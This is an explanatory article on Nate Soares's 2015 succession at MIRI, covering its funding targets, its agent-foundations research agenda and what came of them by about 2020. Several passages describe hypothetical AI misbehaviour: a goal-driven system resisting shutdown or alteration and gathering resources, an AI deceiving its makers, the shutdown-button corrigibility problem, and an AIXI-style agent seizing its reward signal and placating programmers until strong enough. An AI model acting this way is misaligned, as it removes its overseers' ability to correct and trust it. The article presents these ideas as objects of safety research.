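# Nate Soares's "Taking the reins at MIRI" (2015): the plans and what became of them

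## What was MIRI in 2015, and what did Soares's post announce?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than humans. On 1 June 2015 Nate Soares, who had joined as a researcher about fourteen months earlier, succeeded Luke Muehlhauser as executive director. Soares announced the change in a short post, *Introductions* (2015), published on MIRI's blog on 31 May. A second version, *Taking the reins at MIRI* (2015), appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site with close ties to the institute. At the time, MIRI planned to reduce the danger by doing mathematics and hiring more people to do it. By late 2026 it was working mainly for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

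### What MIRI was worried about

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute on 27 July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its stated purpose, according to the Timelines wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Over the next three years, Yudkowsky came to think that a machine far more intelligent than people would not necessarily follow human morality, and the institute's main concern became averting a bad outcome.

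Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI with abilities about as broad as a human's, unlike a program that only plays chess. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a system "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Soares and a colleague, Benja Fallenstein, used this definition in the report announced in MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. MIRI used the term "Friendly AI" in its older writings and "alignment" in later ones.

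A few weeks after taking over, Soares laid out the case for worry in MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015). Humans have a very general ability to solve problems and reach goals, which Soares calls intelligence. Machines could come to have much more of it than humans do. If they did, their decisions would shape the future, much as human decisions do now. Such machines would not be beneficial by default, because a system can be very good at reaching bad goals.

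The argument depends mostly on that point about goals. In *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and his co-authors (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) describe a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can also empty its container, the best way to follow the instruction is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, indefinitely. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. Someone would notice the vacuum cleaner's behaviour and rewrite the instruction, but a very capable system may be harder to correct. A system that picks whichever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid being switched off or altered, since either would leave the task undone. It also has a reason to acquire resources, which help with almost any task. It needs no malice to do either. In the Singularity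 Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter*, the staff told supporters that advanced AI might displace human civilisation merely as a side effect of using carbon, oxygen or physical space that people need to live.

### From conferences to mathematics

For its first twelve years the institute worked largely on building a movement. It ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012. Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009, and many of the institute's visiting fellows had discovered the institute there. Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director by November. In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, published a long critique explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute to donors.

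Muehlhauser then narrowed the organisation's work to research. In December 2012 Singularity University bought the Summit, and a separate nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality, took over the institute's courses on clear thinking. Muehlhauser described the change to supporters as "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". Because of the sale, the institute also had to change its name to avoid confusion with the buyer. The staff chose a bland name because, according to MIRI's January 2013 announcement, researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or partisan.

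*MIRI's Strategy for 2013* explains why MIRI chose mathematics. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a new centre at Cambridge had begun to do public outreach, with a university prestige that MIRI could not match. Research on strategy (how AI might develop, and what anyone could do about it) needed people with rare knowledge, and academics tended to ignore it because it was speculative. A well-defined mathematical problem could interest mathematicians who did not care about the fate of humanity. Within hours of MIRI's posting a draft result, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had read it and left a comment. Another motive, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), was that MIRI expected some strategic insights to come only from doing the technical work.

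One of the mathematical problems concerned an AI system that can rewrite itself, but whose designers want it to do so only after proving that the new version reasons soundly. Results descending from Gödel's incompleteness theorem imply that a consistent, sufficiently powerful formal system cannot, in the obvious way, prove that an equally powerful system is reliable. The AI could therefore verify only successors weaker than itself, which defeats the purpose of self-improvement. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb, and its researchers were looking for ways around it.

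By mid-2014 Muehlhauser considered the new direction a success and wanted to expand it. The three goals in MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* for the next six to twelve months were more research, more researchers and heavy fundraising, with a "stretch" target of $1.7 million for the year. By Muehlhauser's account, MIRI was then the only place offering full-time jobs in the field. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) counts fourteen technical papers and reports, up from ten the year before, and four full-time technical researchers, up from one. Donors gave $1,237,557. Muehlhauser judged that the research programme had grown less than planned, mostly because MIRI had too few staff to run recruitment. MIRI was still tiny, with an annual budget of about $1 million according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015).

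### Why early 2015 felt like a turning point

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014, and Muehlhauser called it the best available summary of the problem MIRI existed to solve. Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking discussed the subject in the press. In MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (July 2015), Soares estimated that fewer than five people in the world had been working on alignment full-time when the book appeared.

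Soares dated the turn to a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on 2–5 January 2015. It was the first conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, a new group around the physicist Max Tegmark. The participants included Russell, the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, then at Google. MIRI sent Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Soares, among others. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on topics well beyond MIRI's concerns, including jobs and the law of self-driving cars. One three-hour session asked whether an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly improve themselves, was science or fiction. Bostrom and Musk spoke at it, and Yudkowsky sat on the panel.

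"I stepped off the plane expecting to field objections," Soares wrote, but he described finding a quickly forming consensus instead. The organisers barred the press and required permission to share another person's remarks, so outsiders can check his impression against little more than the slides that speakers chose to post. The documents that came out of the meeting are easier to judge.

The first was an open letter, which had just over 70 signatures from AI scientists and safety researchers when CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported on it on 11 January. The total later passed 8,000. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and five people from MIRI all signed. Such broad support was new, and the letter's wording helps explain it. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* contains no mention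 of superintelligence or extinction. Even researchers who thought Yudkowsky was wrong about nearly everything could agree that AI was progressing steadily, that its benefits could be huge, and that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

MIRI had more reason to be pleased with the second document, the research priorities paper by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark that accompanied the letter. Soares was an author of seven of its 95 references. These cover questions that MIRI had written up for the occasion, such as how an agent should reason about a world that contains it, and how to build a "corrigible" system, meaning one that does not resist correction or shutdown. All seven are cited in the half of the paper on long-term research. The other half, on unemployment, liability, autonomous weapons and software security, shows no visible influence from MIRI. The paper gave MIRI's problems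 a place on a respectable research agenda, but the field had not accepted MIRI's forecast of an intelligence explosion. Russell and colleagues quote an earlier panel of AI scientists who had reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" while still wanting more research.

Musk then gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants, and by July MIRI had received $300,000 in grant money from the institute.

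### The new director

Muehlhauser announced the handover on 6 May in *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* (2015). He recalled that he had been reluctant to give up research for management in 2011, and said he was now returning to research at GiveWell. The board backed Soares unanimously. As its reasons, Muehlhauser cited the commitment to the mission, technical ability, hard work, quick learning, teamwork, clear communication and grasp of strategy that Soares had shown over a year at MIRI, but no record of running an organisation.

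The post describes running MIRI as Soares's first professional leadership role, after experience with a robotics team, two volunteer theatres, an entrepreneurs' club and "a startup or two". Soares's research record was stronger, though recent. Soares first attended a MIRI workshop in December 2013, while working at Google, and was offered a job soon afterwards. In a year as a research fellow, Soares had worked on a dozen papers, half of them as primary author. Six of the dozen belonged to the technical agenda, the set of papers MIRI had prepared for Puerto Rico. Soares had also written a study guide for students who wanted to enter the field and given talks at three conferences.

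Soares's promotion took a productive researcher off research. MIRI had counted four full-time technical researchers in March, including Soares, and by July Soares was describing a research team of three. Muehlhauser had anticipated this and used his farewell letter to appeal for both researchers and experienced managers.

### What the post announced

Much of the post is about continuity, and nothing in it suggests a change of direction. Soares credited Muehlhauser with greatly improving MIRI and tightening its daily operations, said the two had talked at length over the previous weeks, and promised that Muehlhauser would stay on as a close adviser.

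The post's one commitment was to expand the research team, which Soares called "one of my top priorities". He listed what was already happening. Jessica Taylor had accepted a full-time research post starting in August. MIRI was holding six summer workshops on technical alignment problems, and the second was just ending. It was also preparing a summer fellows programme with the Center for Applied Rationality for people who wanted the skills to do alignment research. These projects addressed the weakness Muehlhauser had identified in March, the lack of capacity to find and train recruits. They were also largely Muehlhauser's, since the workshops were already in the March review, with about 25 researchers confirmed as interested and available.

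Soares also wrote that discussion of long-term AI risk had "finally hit the mainstream", and gave much of the credit to years of movement-building by MIRI's supporters. Muehlhauser, in his review, attributed the 2014 surge in discussion mostly to other people. MIRI had indeed been cutting back its outreach since 2013, but some of those people had been close to MIRI for years. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype founder who helped pay for the Puerto Rico conference and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, had been matching donations to MIRI as early as 2010.

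The LessWrong version opens with three added paragraphs, in which Soares thanks the site's members for their support over the years and hopes to keep and build it as MIRI "moves towards the mainstream". This was tactful, since the community had backed the institute when few academics would. The page is dated 3 June, but Soares wrote there that he would take over "in a few hours", so he must have written the text on the night of 31 May or early on 1 June.

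The post received a score of 95 and ten comments, and most of the popular comments were congratulations. One commenter had worried that Muehlhauser would be hard to replace but no longer did. Another told Soares to keep publishing good technical papers. The comment closest to criticism came from a reader who pleaded with MIRI to apply evidence on how people learn, so that outsiders could better understand its work, and warned that marketing was no substitute for teaching. The reader later withdrew the comment, but the concern was reasonable, since Muehlhauser had acknowledged in his 2014 plan that newcomers found it difficult to contribute at MIRI's workshops without better tutorials.

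Soares wrote little in the post about what the larger team would work on, and he gave no open problems, budget or hiring target. In March Muehlhauser had promised a new strategic plan within a month or two, but the change of director intervened, and MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) confirms that no mid-year plan came out. Soares instead gave the details in stages, first by answering readers' questions in *I am Nate Soares, AMA* (2015) on 11 June, and then in a series of posts for the summer fundraiser that opened in July.

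## What did Soares plan for the staff, the money and the research?

Soares held the AMA ("ask me anything") on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, and answered more than 30 questions in three hours. When one reader asked what the "next level" for MIRI would be, Soares said it would be to grow the research team and engage more with mainstream academia. Once the first team was growing steadily, MIRI could either grow it faster or start a second team with a different approach to alignment, a choice he left to "future-Nate".

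Soares put growth first because three researchers were running workshops, assessing recruits, attending conferences, producing results, writing them up and trying to get them published. Writing was a particular bottleneck. Journals had also rejected several MIRI papers for their "weird AI motivation", though he expected fewer such rejections now. He forecast about as many papers in 2015 as in 2014, with more and better ones from 2016. He called engagement with academia probably the biggest change from Muehlhauser's MIRI, but thought Muehlhauser would have done the same with a larger team.

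Another reader asked how MIRI measured its own success. Soares's first answer was the number of Friendly AIs produced, followed by a smiley. The serious list in Soares's reply covers:

- posts on MIRI's research forum
- papers written, papers published, and papers published in prestigious venues
- papers written with collaborators
- conferences attended
- research associates, and people who had attended a workshop
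- people outside MIRI who had produced a technical result
- the size of the research team
- progress on the core technical problems

Soares called the last of these "very fuzzy" and said this was why MIRI also tracked the concrete numbers. Most of those numbers measure activity. The best checks are the prestigious papers and the results by non-employees, since both require someone outside MIRI to find the problems worthwhile. The list doesn't measure whether AI developers used the work, but in 2015 MIRI did not expect them to for years.

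### Five funding targets

In June Soares thought MIRI was short of talent rather than money, and expected that to reverse by the end of the year if hiring went well. The summer fundraiser opened on 17 July and ran for six weeks. MIRI (2015) published five goals rather than one and described what each would buy. The plans started from a core team of Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Patrick LaVictoire, a Berkeley mathematics PhD who, according to MIRI's *Final fundraiser day* (2015), had joined in March. MIRI already had the money for Taylor and for another researcher who would start in September.

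| Target | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| $250,000 | One to three more researchers, for a team of six to eight, with a year's money in reserve |
| $500,000 | About ten core researchers, one or two type theorists, and a visiting scholar programme |
| $1.5 million | Active recruitment of top mathematicians, and more competitive salaries |
| $3 million | Stronger basic operations, specialised conferences, programming tournaments and larger reserves |
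| $6 million | A second research team with a different approach |

MIRI wanted the type theorists for a side project. Type theory, a field between mathematics and computer science, underlies many of the programs that check proofs. MIRI wanted to study programs that reason about programs like themselves, in code rather than on a whiteboard. This requires a language in which one program can read and check another written in the same language. MIRI's *Targets 1 and 2* (2015) notes that, as far as the staff knew, nobody had managed this in full for Agda, a language of the right kind. The tools might also help to build secure operating systems, which would give MIRI something to offer a neighbouring field.

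If MIRI raised $1.5 million, it would change how it recruited. It had been publishing ideas online and choosing from the people who got in touch. With the money, it would hire a technically able "research steward" to seek out rising mathematicians, run seminars at Berkeley and speak to graduating classes at places like MIT and Stanford. It would also need to pay more. MIRI's *Target 3* (2015) says MIRI had lost potential researchers who wanted to support a family on one income.

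The plan for the top target, which was about six times MIRI's annual budget, was the least settled. MIRI's blog described splitting the research team into several groups, while Soares (2015), on the Effective Altruism Forum, described one new team. Wei Dai, an independent researcher known for work on decision theory, asked what the second approach would be. Soares replied in the comments under So8res's *MIRI's 2015 Summer Fundraiser!* (2015), the LessWrong version of the appeal (So8res is his username there), and said he had not decided. One candidate was the researcher Paul Christiano's idea of reducing alignment to predicting human behaviour reliably. Another was to choose projects that would excite mainstream AI or security professionals and so build ties with academia. The drive closed at $631,957, between the second and third targets, so Soares did not have to decide.

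### The technical agenda

The ten researchers would mostly work on the problems set out the previous December in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). The paper divides alignment into three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues its goals, making sure it helps its programmers correct it, and giving it good goals. Most of the paper's open problems concern reliability. MIRI came to call this kind of work agent foundations.

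None of the planned research involved aligning an existing AI system. Soares and Fallenstein justified this with the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised solution that lists every possible move and reply to the end of the game, then works backwards to find the best first move. No computer can finish the list, but a programmer who understands the method knows what a practical chess program's shortcuts should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent solution for general intelligence before anyone built the practical system.

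*MIRI's Approach*, a fundraiser post of 27 July, describes how the staff looked for such problems. They asked what they would be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler", for instance with vast computing power and a very simple goal. They also avoided crowded topics such as program verification, which Soares and Fallenstein considered crucial but left out because a large community was already studying it. They preferred problems that people could not safely hand over to an AI. For example, an AI with a motive to deceive its makers would be a poor choice to design safeguards against deception.

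One such problem was logical uncertainty. If a box contains a Rube Goldberg machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes, standard probability theory can handle doubt about which machine is in the box. But it assumes that anyone who knows the machine also knows where the ball will land. A person with the complete plans may still not know, because working it out takes too long, and almost all real reasoning has the same limit.

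Logicians' ideal answer was to assign probabilities to statements by spreading probability over all complete and consistent theories. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. But a reasoner would have to know every implication to follow that rule everywhere, and a limited reasoner doesn't. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a version for limited reasoners, who might consider any set of statements that looks consistent so far and drop it when they find a contradiction. They also lacked good starting probabilities. Marcus Hutter and colleagues had defined an attractive set of these in 2013, but Sawin and Demski then proved that no computation can approximate it.

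In the decision theory problem, a program considers each available action, works out what would happen, and chooses the best. But a deterministic program will take only one action, so it is unclear what "would happen" means for the others. Suppose such a program plays a game against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A program that treats its copy's move as fixed will calculate that defecting always earns one more point. So it defects, its copy does the same, and each gets 1 point instead of the 2 they would have got by both cooperating.

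A better theory has to account for the logical link between the two players. This link is easy to describe when the players are perfect copies, but much harder when the opponent runs the same algorithm in another programming language or matches the agent's choice 98% of the time. MIRI had made some progress on this problem. Mihály Bárász and five co-authors, including all three members of MIRI's 2015 core team, had designed programs that read each other's source code and cooperate when they can prove the other will too, without being open to exploitation.

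Soares and Fallenstein used the name "Vingean reflection", after the novelist Vernor Vinge, for reasoning about an agent smarter than oneself. If an AI could predict everything its successor would do, the successor would not be smarter. The AI therefore has to judge the successor in general terms, for example by proving that the successor's reasoning is sound, which is where the Löbian obstacle arises. MIRI had partial solutions in simplified models. Many of the same difficulties reappeared in early probabilistic logics, so replacing strict proof with probabilities did not easily avoid them.

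The toy problem for corrigibility was a shutdown button. The designers want an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, and that tries neither to prevent the press nor to cause it. Penalizing manipulation does not solve this, because a clever agent will look for manipulation that falls outside the definition. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had proposed adjusting the agent's preferences so that it expects to do equally well whether or not the button is pressed. This was a partial fix, and Soares said in the AMA that Fallenstein had found a way to blackmail such an agent.

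Soares and Fallenstein proposed that the system learn its goals from examples, because writing down everything people care about looked hopeless. But if the examples show happy humans labelled "good" and suffering humans labelled "bad", the simplest lesson may be that people value human-shaped objects with happy faces. The system could then fill the world with smiling dolls. To avoid this, it would need to notice which distinctions its examples leave open and ask about those that matter. Even a system that understood what its makers meant might not act on it, just as people use contraceptives despite knowing that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction.

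### AIXI and the diamond problem

When asked what he hoped to achieve in five years, Soares chose "fully naturalized AIXI", a goal that would bring much of this together. AIXI is Hutter's 2000 mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent.

AIXI builds on a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Solomonoff treated the world as an unknown computer program that produces a stream of data. His predictor gives every possible program a weight that halves with each extra bit of length, so simpler explanations count for more. It discards the programs that contradict the data so far and predicts the next bit from the weighted remainder. Hutter added actions and rewards. For each course of action, AIXI calculates the reward it would receive under every remaining program and takes the weighted average. It then takes the first step of the course with the highest average.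 No real computer can run this, since the list of programs is infinite, but the definition is precise and shows what a practical learner might try to approximate.

AIXI fails as a model of a real AI because it is not part of the world it reasons about. It considers only computable worlds, and AIXI itself is not computable, so none of those worlds contains it. A real AI runs on a machine inside its world, where people can damage, copy or rewrite it. It is also much smaller than the world it must understand, whereas Solomonoff's method depends, in Soares's words, on the reasoner being "just friggin' bigger than the environment".

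Another flaw is AIXI's goal of maximising a reward signal that arrives with its observations. The surest way to do that is to seize control of the signal. Soares and Fallenstein argued that punishing such attempts would only give the agent a reason to placate its programmers until it was strong enough to succeed.

The obvious fix is to give the agent a goal about the world instead. Soares's example was to make as much diamond as possible. Yudkowsky (2015) had described this problem in April, in *Diamond maximizer*, and explained the choice of diamond. Diamond can be defined physically, so there is no need to argue about human values. Soares said that even with unlimited computing power he would not know how to write the program.

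To see why, suppose an AI's designers award it a point per second for every carbon atom bonded to four other carbon atoms. The AI at first models the world as atoms, then learns nuclear physics and models it as protons, neutrons and electrons. It ought to conclude that "carbon" now means atoms with six protons, and perhaps ask its makers about isotopes. It might instead decide that none of these things is true carbon, and search the universe for some. A faster computer would not help, because nobody has specified what it should compute.

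A fully naturalized AIXI would define an ideal agent without these faults. The definition would cover agents that are part of the world and smaller than it, which requires a theory of logical uncertainty. It would also specify what "would happen" if the agent took actions that it never takes, and allow goals about the world rather than about a signal. Soares described having this definition as knowing how to "brute force" a Friendly AI. Researchers would still have needed a theory for agents with limited computing power, and then a practical design. Soares called five years "wildly optimistic" and said he would be thrilled with concrete progress on any one topic in the agenda.

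### Two paths to a good outcome

In a late reply to Wei Dai, Soares explained why such remote theory might matter. He could see only two ways for things to go well. One was to build an aligned AGI powerful enough to stop misaligned systems from improving themselves out of control. The other was a great deal of global coordination, so that humanity could either proceed slowly or go straight to emulating human brains in software. Both looked hard to him. He found aligned AGI "slightly more promising" but strongly supported attempts to make the other path more feasible.

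Another reader asked which work on existential risk was most neglected, and Soares answered "Policy work / international coordination." He explained that someone had to ensure that developers actually built an aligned AI, and that an arms race would make this much harder. He also expected to spend far more of his own time on global coordination than he had as a researcher. Yet none of the five funding targets included policy work, and *MIRI's Approach* describes coordination as important but outside MIRI's focus. This was a defensible division of labour for a tiny group of mathematicians, but it meant that MIRI relied almost entirely on a path its director considered only slightly better than the alternative.

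The plan also needed time before AI arrived, and Soares said he didn't know how much there would be. His 90% confidence interval for its arrival ran from 5 to 80 years, assuming no global catastrophe came first.

### The objections

Several readers doubted that the research would help. One asked how MIRI could stay relevant to future developers when it had no working AGI to test its ideas on. Soares compared MIRI's work to Andrey Kolmogorov's on the foundations of probability. If someone had asked Kolmogorov for the chance that his theory would prove useful, he could have replied that he was still working out what "chance" meant. Soares also denied that theorists work without feedback. He cited Fallenstein's blackmail result as an example and wrote that feedback does not get much more concrete than "your idea provably doesn't work".

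The reply is sound but doesn't settle the reader's question, which was whether future AI systems will resemble the model of shutdown closely enough for a repaired version to matter. A proof that the model is broken can't establish that. Soares did list ways in which the theory could turn out to be irrelevant. MIRI might not finish in time, or someone else might finish first, which he would count as a win. It might also be possible to build a safe AGI without understanding why it works, though Soares did not consider that "likely enough to bet the universe on".

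Peter Hurford, a writer on effective altruism, had argued in an earlier article that donors should be sceptical of unproven causes, and a reader asked for Soares's response. Soares denied that alignment was speculative. He said that billions of dollars a year were going into making AI more capable, and he compared safety research to working on nuclear containment in 1942, when the Manhattan Project was already under way. Hurford had also argued that people are bad at influencing the distant future on purpose. Soares agreed about social change but thought mathematics was different, because Church and Turing had succeeded in laying foundations for computing, Shannon for information theory and Kolmogorov for probability. He argued that if any single team was likely to fail, donors should fund more teams.

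However, a list of successes doesn't establish a success rate, and Soares invited others to put numbers on the claim. Those pioneers also didn't have to finish before a rival technology arrived. Hurford said in the discussion that he regretted the word "unproven". He had meant causes that lack tight feedback and experiments, and he thought MIRI met that standard in some ways but not in others. Another commenter suggested that proofs might give MIRI the feedback but not the experiments.

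Wei Dai asked the hardest question, which raised two risks. Mainstream AI might succeed by trial and error, or by imitating the brain, and make MIRI's theory irrelevant, or the theory might work and help someone else build a dangerous AI sooner. Soares accepted the second risk. He wrote that a good theory of logical uncertainty was "quite likely to shorten AI timelines". But he believed the default path led almost entirely to disaster, so speeding it up would mostly hasten disasters that were coming anyway, while the theory would make some good outcomes possible. He would rather have ten years and systems with solid foundations than twenty years and systems made of "19 years of hacks and 1 year of patches".

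A hypothetical example shows how much depends on that pessimism. Suppose the chance of a good outcome without MIRI's theory is 2%, and faster progress would halve it. The loss is one percentage point, so a theory that adds five points is well worth having. If the chance is 40%, halving it loses twenty points and the theory does net harm. The lost decade could also have been used to build international coordination, which Soares himself called the most neglected work. Soares and Fallenstein had conceded in the agenda that their topics could help people to design intelligent systems in general. They argued in defence that an aligned system needs theory that a misaligned one does not. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a later revision of the agenda, sharpened this argument.

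In his answer, Soares said much less about the possibility that AI would arrive by another route. Dai raised it again during the fundraiser, when Soares asked which second approach Dai would favour. Dai thought that artificial neural networks, programs that learn from data through layers of simple connected units, were on course to become the first AGI. Other teams were starting to work on making them safer. Dai wanted a team to ask what would happen when such a system became very powerful without quite sharing human values. Soares did not reply to the suggestion in that thread.

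## Did MIRI grow, publish and make the research progress it hoped for?

By the end of 2019 MIRI had almost twenty research staff, about twice as many as it had hoped to support with the money raised in 2015. It had also produced a theoretical result that impressed at least one prominent outsider. But from 2018 it kept most of its research private, and in December 2020 Soares wrote that the part he had been most excited about had "largely failed".

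### Money and staff

The 2015 summer drive drew 263 donors and was MIRI's biggest until then, according to MIRI's *Our summer fundraising drive is complete!* (2015). The total passed the target meant to pay for about ten core researchers, but MIRI did not hire that quickly. On the drive's last day, it announced three recruits. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had worked as an algorithmic trader, started the next day. Scott Garrabrant arrived around the end of the year, after a mathematics PhD. Bárász, the lead author of the paper on programs that cooperate by reading each other's code, put off the move and still had not started in October 2016.

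That autumn MIRI had seven technical researchers. It wanted 13 to 17 and expected to stop growing once it reached that size. Its 2016 fundraiser raised $589,248, short of the basic target of $750,000, and later donations had to close the gap.

MIRI received much more money in 2017. An investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum gave $1.01 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *MIRI’s July 2017 Newsletter* (2017), which also lists four researchers who joined and two, Taylor and LaVictoire, who left. Cryptocurrency made up 42% of contributions in 2017, according to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019). In October 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, added $3.75 million over three years.

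MIRI then set a new goal of adding around ten research staff in two years, mostly software engineers (MIRI 2017). The research staff had grown by only two after the first year (MIRI 2018), but by December 2019 MIRI had added eight, and a ninth was due to join in February (MIRI 2019).

| Year | Research staff | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3 in July, 6 around the end of the year | $1.65 million |
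| 2016 | 7 in the autumn | $1.73 million |
| 2017 | about 11 in December | $2.1 million |
| 2018 | about 14 at the end of the year | $3.75 million |
| 2019 | 19 in December | about $6 million |
| 2020 | 20 expected from February | $7.7 million |

The staff figures for 2017 and 2018 come from subtracting later hires from the 2019 total. According to MIRI (2025), its spending and team size both peaked in 2020. Spending $6 million in 2019 doesn't mean that MIRI had reached its top 2015 target, because each target was a sum to raise in a single fundraising drive, not an annual cost.

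MIRI came within one or two people of its hiring goal, but the growth cost much more than planned. In 2017, MIRI expected to spend $3.5 million in 2019, but it spent about $6 million. The overruns began in 2018, when MIRI spent extra on recruitment workshops and paid internships, raised salaries that had been well below market rates, and put about $300,000 into a new office.

### The 2016 review

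Open Philanthropy examined MIRI's research in unusual detail before making its first grant in 2016. Four technical advisers (including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei) and eight outside academics between them reviewed five recent papers and results that MIRI had chosen. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other research it might fund. It likened the total output to one to three years' work by an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student. The advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Wei Dai had raised much the same worry in 2015. Fallenstein and Ramana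 Kumar's paper on a theorem prover that reasons about itself did better, and its reviewer found it technically impressive.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It made the grant partly because it doubted its own verdict on MIRI's work, which few people were qualified to judge, and partly to reward MIRI for describing the alignment problem early. Its reservations included MIRI's limited engagement with mainstream academia, which Soares had promised to improve.

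Soares thought the papers were a poor test. He had predicted an 8% chance that outside reviewers would call one of them good. He argued that the hard part had been finding the right questions, and that reviewers could not see this without long conversations. A commenter under MIRI's 2016 appeal found that worrying, because Dewey had worked with MIRI before and still wasn't persuaded. The commenter said that blaming a lack of understanding made MIRI seem "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". The commenter later lost a $1,000 bet that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favourable.

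### Logical induction

The bet depended on "Logical Induction", a paper by Garrabrant and four colleagues that MIRI released in September 2016, after the review. The paper gives a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

The method treats probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. Every day a slow but reliable process proves a few more theorems, traders place their orders, and the reasoner sets new prices. Every computer program that can work out its orders reasonably quickly is a trader. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The paper requires that no trader can exploit the reasoner, and gives an algorithm that meets this requirement.

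Suppose that a tenth of certain far-off digits of pi are 7s, and that no quick calculation can predict which. If the reasoner keeps giving each one a 30% chance of being a 7, a trader can keep selling it shares for 30 cents that pay $1 if the digit is a 7. The trader has to pay out about one time in ten, so it makes an average profit of 20 cents a share. By repeating this forever, it could make unlimited money from a limited stake. A reasoner that meets the requirement therefore has to move its price for each digit towards 10 cents, until a proof reveals what that digit is.

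The same reasoning deals with the difficulty about implications that Soares and Fallenstein described in 2014. If A implies B, but shares in B are cheaper than shares in A, a trader that has noticed the implication can buy B, sell A and make a sure profit. The reasoner can start without knowing every implication, as long as it stops losing money on them in the long run. The method's main weakness is that this guarantee covers only the long run, so its prices on any particular day may be bad. The algorithm is also much too slow to use.

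Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) cites a very positive review of the work as a main reason for the $3.75 million grant. The reviewer was a machine-learning researcher who cared about AI safety and whom the field regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinion, but it now saw a stronger case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

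Open Philanthropy later made larger grants to MIRI, giving $2,652,500 over two years in 2019 and $7,703,750 in 2020. MIRI (2020) expected the 2020 grant and the remainder of the 2019 one to cover about 60% of its budget for two years. The increases are weak evidence that Open Philanthropy had come to think better of the research, because it wrote both times that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and a committee set the amounts by combining its members' judgements.

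### How close MIRI came to naturalized AIXI

In a question session MIRI held in October 2016, Soares said that logical induction was serious progress on two of the big open problems, "maybe three" (MIRI, 2016). He saw it as a promising step towards naturalized AIXI, his five-year goal from 2015.

MIRI also scored its own progress each year, from 1 for "limited" to 5 for "sizable". MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) gives these results:

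| Research area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty, and learning from inside the world | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reasoning about smarter agents (Vingean reflection) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Tolerance of errors, including corrigibility | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Giving the system good goals | 1 | 2 | 1 |

MIRI scored its own progress, so the pattern of the scores is more informative than their level. Two of the three challenges in the 2014 agenda, correcting an AI system and giving it good goals, never scored above 2. Most of the progress was on the third, building a reliable agent, and it slowed after logical induction. For 2018, Garrabrant had predicted a 3 for work on how an agent models a world that contains it, but gave it a 1, and gave decision theory a 2. Those scores covered only published work, and by then MIRI was publishing less than Garrabrant had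 expected.

The main publication of 2018 was "Embedded Agency", by Garrabrant and Abram Demski. It presents MIRI's scattered problems as parts of one unsolved problem, how to define good reasoning and decision-making for an agent that is part of its environment. This was an accurate account of what naturalized AIXI would have to solve, and MIRI described it as an introduction to the research rather than a solution.

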